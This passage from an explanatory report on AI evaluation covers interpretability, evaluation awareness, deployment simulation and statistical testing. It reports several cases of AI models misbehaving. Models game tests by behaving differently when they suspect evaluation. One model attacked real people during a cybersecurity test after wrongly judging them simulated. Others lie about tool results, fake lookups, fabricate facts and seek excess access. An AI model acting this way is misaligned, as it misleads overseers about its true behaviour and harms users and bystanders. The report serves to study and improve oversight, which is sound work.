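However, a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the feature was the main cause. The same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. According to the graph, most of the push towards chocolate came from features unrelated to the supposed biases, but reversing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

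The tests are also coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often beyond their normal range. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse many layers later, as small discrepancies accumulated.

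### The return to single neurons

Most of these methods exist because researchers thought single neurons could not be interpreted. In late 2026 several groups challenged that assumption. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

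Cammarata argues that many apparently mixed neurons developed from a single idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. The 90 per cent figure, which Cammarata presents as a rough guide, comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name John. To read these contributions, they used a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global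 Workspace in Language Models*, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model made up of many small sub-networks, or experts, only some of which process each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model judged with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and most random passages have nothing to do with, say, a neuron for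 Colorado.

The small share of neurons needed may understate how hard these models are to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a person could not read 286,000 descriptions to understand a single token.

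Earlier comparisons of features and neurons also disagree. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found transcoder features clearly more interpretable than neurons, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features did.

If the newer findings hold, researchers can trace influences between the model's own parts without first training an imperfect substitute. That would remove the reconstruction error, but not the difficulty with attention. The practical gains so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons in open models usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as effective as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped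 auditors find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

### From one prompt to all prompts

Tracing how a model found the capital of Texas doesn't show how it answers questions about capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates on certain prompts and may or may not operate on others. For example, they found signs that Haiku planned its rhymes in advance in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model didn't plan in the other half or the transcoder lacked the right features.

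Whether researchers find a mechanism can depend on the prompts they choose. In the model trained to exploit biases, one feature for those biases was active on all 100 short messages when they were formatted as a chat with an assistant, but on only one when they appeared as plain text. Researchers who audited the model using only plain text would almost certainly have missed the feature.

Studying more cases helps, but slowly. If researchers confirm a mechanism on 20 prompts drawn at random from a system's real traffic, and find no exceptions, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 14 per cent of that traffic. A fault like the one that appeared when users mentioned fishing trips could lie entirely within that share. Published case studies are not random samples, so they don't support even the 14 per cent limit.

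In principle, researchers could avoid sampling by reading the connections between features directly, because these are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this for small sums, where features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed a feature for answers ending in 5. Elsewhere they found most connections hard to understand, partly because a connection's effect depends on attention, which changes with the prompt. For forecasting, a probe that works reliably on realistic prompts may be more useful than a mechanism that researchers have confirmed on only one prompt.

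### Who can use these methods

The methods differ greatly in the access they need:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Changing inputs and repeating runs | Ability to send prompts |
| Shapley values | The same, with many more runs |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights, to compute gradients |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples |
| Single neurons | Weights |
| Autoencoders and attribution graphs | Weights, plus a trained autoencoder or transcoder |

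Training a transcoder takes considerable computing power and effort, but researchers can share the trained transcoder. The free program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on any model that already has transcoders. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, hosts replications of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations.

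An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore use every method in the table, if it has the expertise. A customer of a commercial service generally receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can use only the first two methods unless the provider examines the internals on its behalf. Studying an open model instead is a poor substitute. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire papers, testingthewaters (2026) writes that it is reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer, but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

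## How well do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

Customers can rarely look inside a commercial model, so most of what they know before using it comes from tests. Developers run these before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. A developer might report that its model gave a harmful answer to 2 per cent of a set of difficult prompts, but that doesn't mean 2 per cent of users will get one.

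### Why a test score may not carry over

The failure rate in use is an average over everything people ask:

rate in use = Σ_k w_k × r_k

Here w_k is the share of requests that are of kind k, and r_k is how often the model fails on that kind. A test can misjudge this total in three ways:

- **Narrow coverage:** the test contains no requests of some kind, so it misses the failures they cause.
- **Unrepresentative prompts:** the test contains the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions, so the weights w_k are wrong.
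- **Evaluation awareness:** the model recognises that it is probably in a test and behaves differently, so the rates r_k are wrong.

Developers often choose difficult prompts on purpose, because ordinary ones seldom cause failures. This makes the failure rate in the test far higher than the rate in use, and it can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose that 99 per cent of real requests are routine, but a test is half routine and half difficult:

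| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on routine requests | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures on difficult requests | 20% | 5% |
| Failures in the test | 10.05% | 2.75% |
| Failures in use | 0.30% | 0.55% |

Model B looks much safer in the test but fails nearly twice as often in use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's tests with the answers ChatGPT users later received. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of answers that helped with violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on prompts that had caused trouble before, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers among users. Difficult prompts are still useful for showing how badly a model can behave in situations that few users will create.

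### Can a model recognise a test?

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognise tests by showing it transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. They score its answers with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. Its 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from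 each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

Li and colleagues also found two weaknesses in this kind of measurement. First, a question that brings out one model's ability can leave another performing near chance, so they chose the best questions for each model separately. Second, models' judgements depend on the style of the model that wrote the transcript. In one experiment, all six judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A study that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another may therefore partly measure how well models recognise a writing style.

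Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at whether the model thought about being tested unprompted, which is different from recognising a test when asked. The model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

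Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The undercount may be growing. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model that can solve such problems without written working could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

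Anthropic therefore looks at activations as well as text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to something it did. The score was 6 or more for 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. This figure and AISI's 96 per cent measure different things, because a model may wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does.

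### What difference does it make?

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, and there is some evidence for this. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, removing a model's evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding evaluation awareness reduced it.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler experiment on a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

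OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

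They then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. So a model's guess about what an evaluator wants may affect its behaviour more than its recognition of a test. If it thinks the test measures persistence, for example, it may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get round. This could also explain why peralice's line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the words "measures agent behaviour" hint at the test's purpose as well as showing that it is a test.

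A percentage for evaluation awareness is hard to use without an estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no such estimate for Mythos 5.2, in size or even in direction. A reader of the 43 per cent figure therefore can't tell whether the model is more or less dangerous than its test results suggest.

Models can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real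 people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

### Simulating a deployment with past conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to deal with all three problems at once by testing new models on conversations that real users had already had. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

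1. They draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model, working from fixed instructions, checks every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that it marks is the forecast.
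5. After release, the same checks run on real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

A random sample of real messages contains each kind of request in roughly its true proportion, so nobody has to guess the weights w_k. The method covers only one answer per conversation, so it can't capture how a user would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

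The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were forms of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Simulated conversations also look much less like tests than traditional tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

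In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model usually continues conversations that a different model began, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model are hard to remove. Even after they regenerated the last nine messages of each conversation, which model wrote the original still accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. The problem would probably be larger when a company continues a rival's conversations than when OpenAI moves from one GPT-5 model to the next.

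### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used the company's "challenging prompts", a set that had produced misbehaviour in the past. The other assumed each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. It can be compared with the challenging prompts on nine categories of harmful content across three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

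The 13 cases where rates changed a lot make the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts look larger than it is, for two reasons. First, nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, and over all 27 cases the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. Second, in 3 of the 13 cases the challenging prompts produced no failures in either model, so they gave no direction, and the study counted this as an error. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the challenging prompts 7 times.

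Forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale and over 60 combinations of model and category. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will have a high correlation. Among GPT-5.4's answers, for example, fabricated facts were about 150 times as frequent as remarks about being in a test. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

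Some of GPT-5.4's rates show how uneven the results were. All are per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it also forecast that calculator hacking would become much rarer, when the real rate turned out to be 21 times the forecast. (In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up.)

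For the formal comparison, the researchers used a score that punishes a forecast for making the real outcome improbable. If the forecast rate is p and the behaviour occurs K times in N answers,

loss = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

On average over the 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It had a lower loss in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, where smaller changes made the no-change assumption more accurate.

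The total also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, and excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. Twenty categories are too few to show whether the simulation is the better predictor.

The simulation had a lower loss than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. The average difference was only just significant, and the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the outcomes.

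The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers improved the method after release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

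The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success so far, in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release if OpenAI had run it then. The researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour with GPT-5.4. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to detect anything more frequent than about 3 in 100,000, if the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

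### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had gone on to have with GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's time, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the real rate. Then

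r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both runs. The second measures the effect of the environment, because the conversations come from the same period. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 2, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

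For the categories with the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the test environment. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but they haven't yet published a new blind test that confirms this.

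Changes in what people ask are harder to fix with engineering. A typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the system prompt during these periods, which may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations would be better.

Agents are also difficult to test because their next step depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed. Running an untested model on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' outputs, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

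A third model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, at least as judged by a model, but it doesn't test whether forecasts for agents are accurate.

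### The method's reliance on users' conversations

Deployment simulation relies on a company's large record of what people have said to its product. OpenAI used conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and its software first removed account details and identifying information. The study reports only totals and statistical comparisons. Still, the new model has to process what people wrote, and a conversation about an illness or a dispute at work can identify someone even without a name.

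These choices also limit what the forecasts cover. The main study left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and customers who reach the models through their own software. The sample therefore excludes a hospital or bank that builds a system on GPT-5.4, and its own instructions and documents would also change the deployment context. People who refuse to share their data may use the product differently from those who agree, so the sample could become less representative if many more refused.

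Outsiders can't repeat the study because only OpenAI has the conversations. The researchers therefore tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for agreeing to the release of their chats. The researchers had each of three models continue 100,000 of these conversations.

| | Recent ChatGPT conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
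| Average error in the forecast rate | factor of 1.75 | factor of 2.44 |
| Who can use them | OpenAI | Anyone |

Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more often were also right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is quite good for conversations two or three years old, and it would give a regulator or a research group a rough idea of which failures are common, but not much more.

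Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's full chain of thought. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misleading behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. It also contains nothing like a modern agent's work.

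### Behaviours too rare to appear in a sample

Even a very large simulation will usually miss the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a sample of 1 million is about 10 per cent. A service with 500 million conversations would still produce about 50 cases.

One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1 per cent of conversations as risky, and the model fails in 10 of 50,000 of these, or 0.02 per cent. If it never fails elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.02 per cent of 1 per cent, or 2 in a million. A random sample would have needed about 5 million conversations to produce ten failures. The estimate will be too low if the model also fails in conversations the filter doesn't mark, because those failures will go unseen.

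Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. A prompt that produced nothing harmful in a test may still have a small chance of producing something harmful each time someone sends it, which they call its elicitation probability. The probability that a model writes one particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone with access to those can calculate a one-in-a-million chance without running the model a million times. Estimating the probability of behaviour that could take many forms requires repeated sampling, which takes more computation.

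They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The theory of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, suggests a regular pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

so the points lie near a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the most dangerous prompts in their sample and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in use.

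Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so it has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Typical chance of failure for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
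| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

In this case, a test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no failures, but a million prompts would probably include one that fails about once in every 15 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of such rare failures worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

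The forecast depends on extending a line beyond the range that someone has checked, and nothing guarantees that the pattern continues there. Even if it does, a small error in the slope grows with every tenfold step. The forecast also requires test prompts that come from the same source as the real ones. People trying to defeat a model's safeguards don't choose prompts at random, so the worst case may occur much sooner than forecast.

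### Forecasting an answer before it begins

The methods described so far predict how often a behaviour will occur across many prompts. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tries to predict what a model is likely to do with one particular prompt, before the model writes anything.

They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. They recorded its activations at one layer while it read a prompt, let it write four answers with different random seeds, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer:

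A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T

Here a_t is the list of activations at the answer's t-th token, and T is the number of tokens. They then trained a separate program, which they call a metamodel, to predict A from the activations on the prompt. Some versions predict only the average of A over the possible answers, while others also predict how much A varies between answers.

The forecasts improved as the training set grew to 500,000 prompts, and the metamodels also worked on two collections of prompts unlike those in training. They were better at identifying which prompts would produce varied answers than at estimating how varied the answers would be. On average, they predicted between 1.3 and 2 times as much variance as the researchers observed.

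To test whether the forecasts could warn of bad behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecasts. They compared the results with those of simpler probes that used the prompt's activations directly. One of the metamodels beat the simpler probes on all four groups of behaviour, which included self-harm and deception, but some of the gains were small. Another language model had labelled which answers were bad, with little human checking.

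More surprisingly, the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. A cheap model could therefore screen prompts for an expensive one. But the result also suggests that much of what the metamodels predict comes from the prompt's subject matter, which any competent model would follow, rather than from one model's habits. Averaging over a whole answer would also hide a single harmful sentence in an otherwise ordinary reply.

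### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on selected prompts | Access to the model and a way to grade answers | Behaviour in difficult situations |
| Deployment simulation | The same, plus recent conversations from real users | How often known behaviours will occur among similar users |
| Simulation with public chats | The same, with a public dataset in place of private records | Roughly which behaviours are common |
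| Extrapolation to rare behaviours | Failure probabilities for a sample of realistic prompts | The risk from the worst prompts in a much larger number |
| Forecasting activations | The weights of an open model and a trained metamodel | The likely content and variety of answers to one prompt |

Only the last method could flag a particular answer before a user sees it, and it is the furthest from practical use. Deployment simulation gives the most useful numbers for deciding whether to release a model, but they describe a whole population of users.

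All of these methods also assume that future prompts will resemble those in the sample. Williams and colleagues tested successive models in one family, and they warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For instance, when a company first connects a chatbot to its customers' bank accounts, people will start to make requests that appear in no past conversation.

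## How can an organisation test a model for its own use?

A housing office wants a language model to mark tenants' letters as urgent or not urgent. Developers' forecasts from user traffic describe other people's conversations, and the spreads that researchers publish come from other tasks, so neither can tell the office how well this will work. But the office has years of its own letters. Even if it can only send prompts and read outputs, it can run a useful test:

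1. Fix the whole system and write down every setting.
2. Draw a random sample of past letters, and have staff label them without seeing the model's labels.
3. Reword each letter without changing what it reports.
4. Run every version several times.
5. Compare the distributions of labels with one another and with the staff's labels.
6. Repeat the test after every update.

The main published method is the framework that Garcia-Lorite and Merino proposed in October 2026. It counts the answers to a repeated prompt and provides ways to compare the counts when something changes.

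In this example, the office receives 50,000 letters a year, of which 5,000 are urgent. The worst mistake is to mark an urgent letter as not urgent, and only this mistake counts as a failure here.

### Fixing the system

A test result applies only to the system the office tested, so the settings to record include the model's exact version, the instructions, the temperature, the amount of reasoning and how each letter reaches the model.

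Small differences in how a model receives information can change its answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino told a Gemini model "I am nigerian" and asked it for the best album ever. When the statement came in a separate message before the question, the answers varied. When it came in the same message or in an uploaded file, all 300 runs gave the same answer. So if the live system will attach letters as files, the office should test it with attached files rather than by pasting the letters into a chat window.

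The system also includes the rule that turns the model's text into a label. In another of their experiments, the model had to grade a borrower whose correct grade was medium risk. In some answers, it began with "High risk" and then corrected the grade in its explanation. These answers were wrong if only the first grade counted, but every answer to that prompt was correct when read to the end.

Testing a model with reasoning on can miss a fault that appears when reasoning is off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the right answer about as often as a copy trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off it did so 30 percentage points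 less often. If an office tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, the earlier results may not apply.

### No failures in 300 letters

Suppose the model makes no failures on 300 letters. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. The shortcut for this is the rule of three:

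upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Here n is the number of independent cases, none of which failed. The rule is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, if the trial had more than 30 patients.

One per cent of 50,000 is 500 letters a year. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 500. The usual formula for an error bar, √(p(1 − p)/n), would give a width of zero here, wrongly implying that the system is certain to make no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

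Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 clean results to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

The office should also check how many of its 300 letters were urgent. A random sample would include only about 30 urgent letters, and even if the model caught all of them, it could still be missing nearly 10 per cent of urgent letters in general. If staff instead search the records for 300 urgent letters and the model catches them all, the bound is 1 per cent of urgent letters, or 50 a year.

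### Why 1,500 rewordings are not 1,500 tests

The next tenant with a broken boiler will describe it in different words, so the office rewords each of the 300 letters five times. If the model makes no failures on any of the 1,500 rewordings, it is tempting to divide 3 by 1,500 and announce a bound of 0.2 per cent. But a model that understands one version of a letter will probably understand the others, so each extra version adds little information. The standard correction is the design effect:

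design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each letter, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same letter. With five versions and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.8 = 4.2. The 1,500 results are equivalent to about 1,500 / 4.2 = 357 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.8 per cent. However many rewordings are tested, each of the 300 original letters can provide the equivalent of no more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 independent results, or 375 in all.

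Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the rule of three gives only a rough guide, and prefers a model in which the failure rate varies from letter to letter. If the test finds no failures, the office can't estimate the correlation, because all the results are the same. It should then assume a high correlation or take a value from an earlier trial that included some failures.

Repeated runs of the same text give overlapping information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by a language model typically gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Separate letters can overlap too, for instance if 40 tenants write about the same burst pipe. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for widening error bars when questions come in related groups like this.

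### The flip rate

Rewording is still worthwhile because accuracy doesn't measure the flip rate, which is the share of letters whose label changes under at least one rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses the same definition for yes-or-no questions about medical images.

Here is how the model might do on 300 letters and one rewording of each:

| | Rewording labelled correctly | Rewording labelled wrongly |
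|---|---|---|
| Original labelled correctly | 255 | 15 |
| Original labelled wrongly | 15 | 15 |

Accuracy is 90 per cent with either wording, but 30 letters changed label, a flip rate of 10 per cent. Average accuracy does not show this because the letters that became wrong cancel out those that became right. With five rewordings and 90 per cent accuracy on every version, the flip rate could range from 0 per cent, if the model always gets the same letters wrong, to 60 per cent, if it gets different letters wrong on each version.

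Real models show the same pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, the newest of which are now well behind the best. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but a model's results conflicted between wordings on up to 47 per cent of questions. One small Qwen model was as accurate on the original questions as by majority vote across all wordings, although the result changed for 23 per cent of the questions. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a medical image model that was right 78.7 per cent of the time, but 74 per cent of its predictions flipped when the question was reworded.

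A flip rate is only informative if the rewordings keep the original meaning. Changing "no heating since Tuesday" to "the heating has been playing up" removes the fact that makes the letter urgent. Faghih and colleagues discarded rewordings that were too close to the original, then used two automatic checks for changes in meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Office staff could check a sample of rewordings in the same way.

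Some flips also happen by chance. If the model marks a letter urgent in 90 per cent of runs, six runs of the same letter have a 47 per cent chance of not all agreeing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed closed models' answers about as often as repeating the question unchanged did. The office should therefore run each original letter as many times as it runs the rewordings, and compare the two flip rates.

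### Comparing distributions

The flip rate treats a letter that barely changed and one that reversed completely as the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's measures tell them apart. Suppose the model sees an urgent letter 20 times in its original wording and 20 times in a new one:

| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Share of unacceptable answers | 10% | 40% |
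| Effective number of labels | 1.38 | 1.96 |

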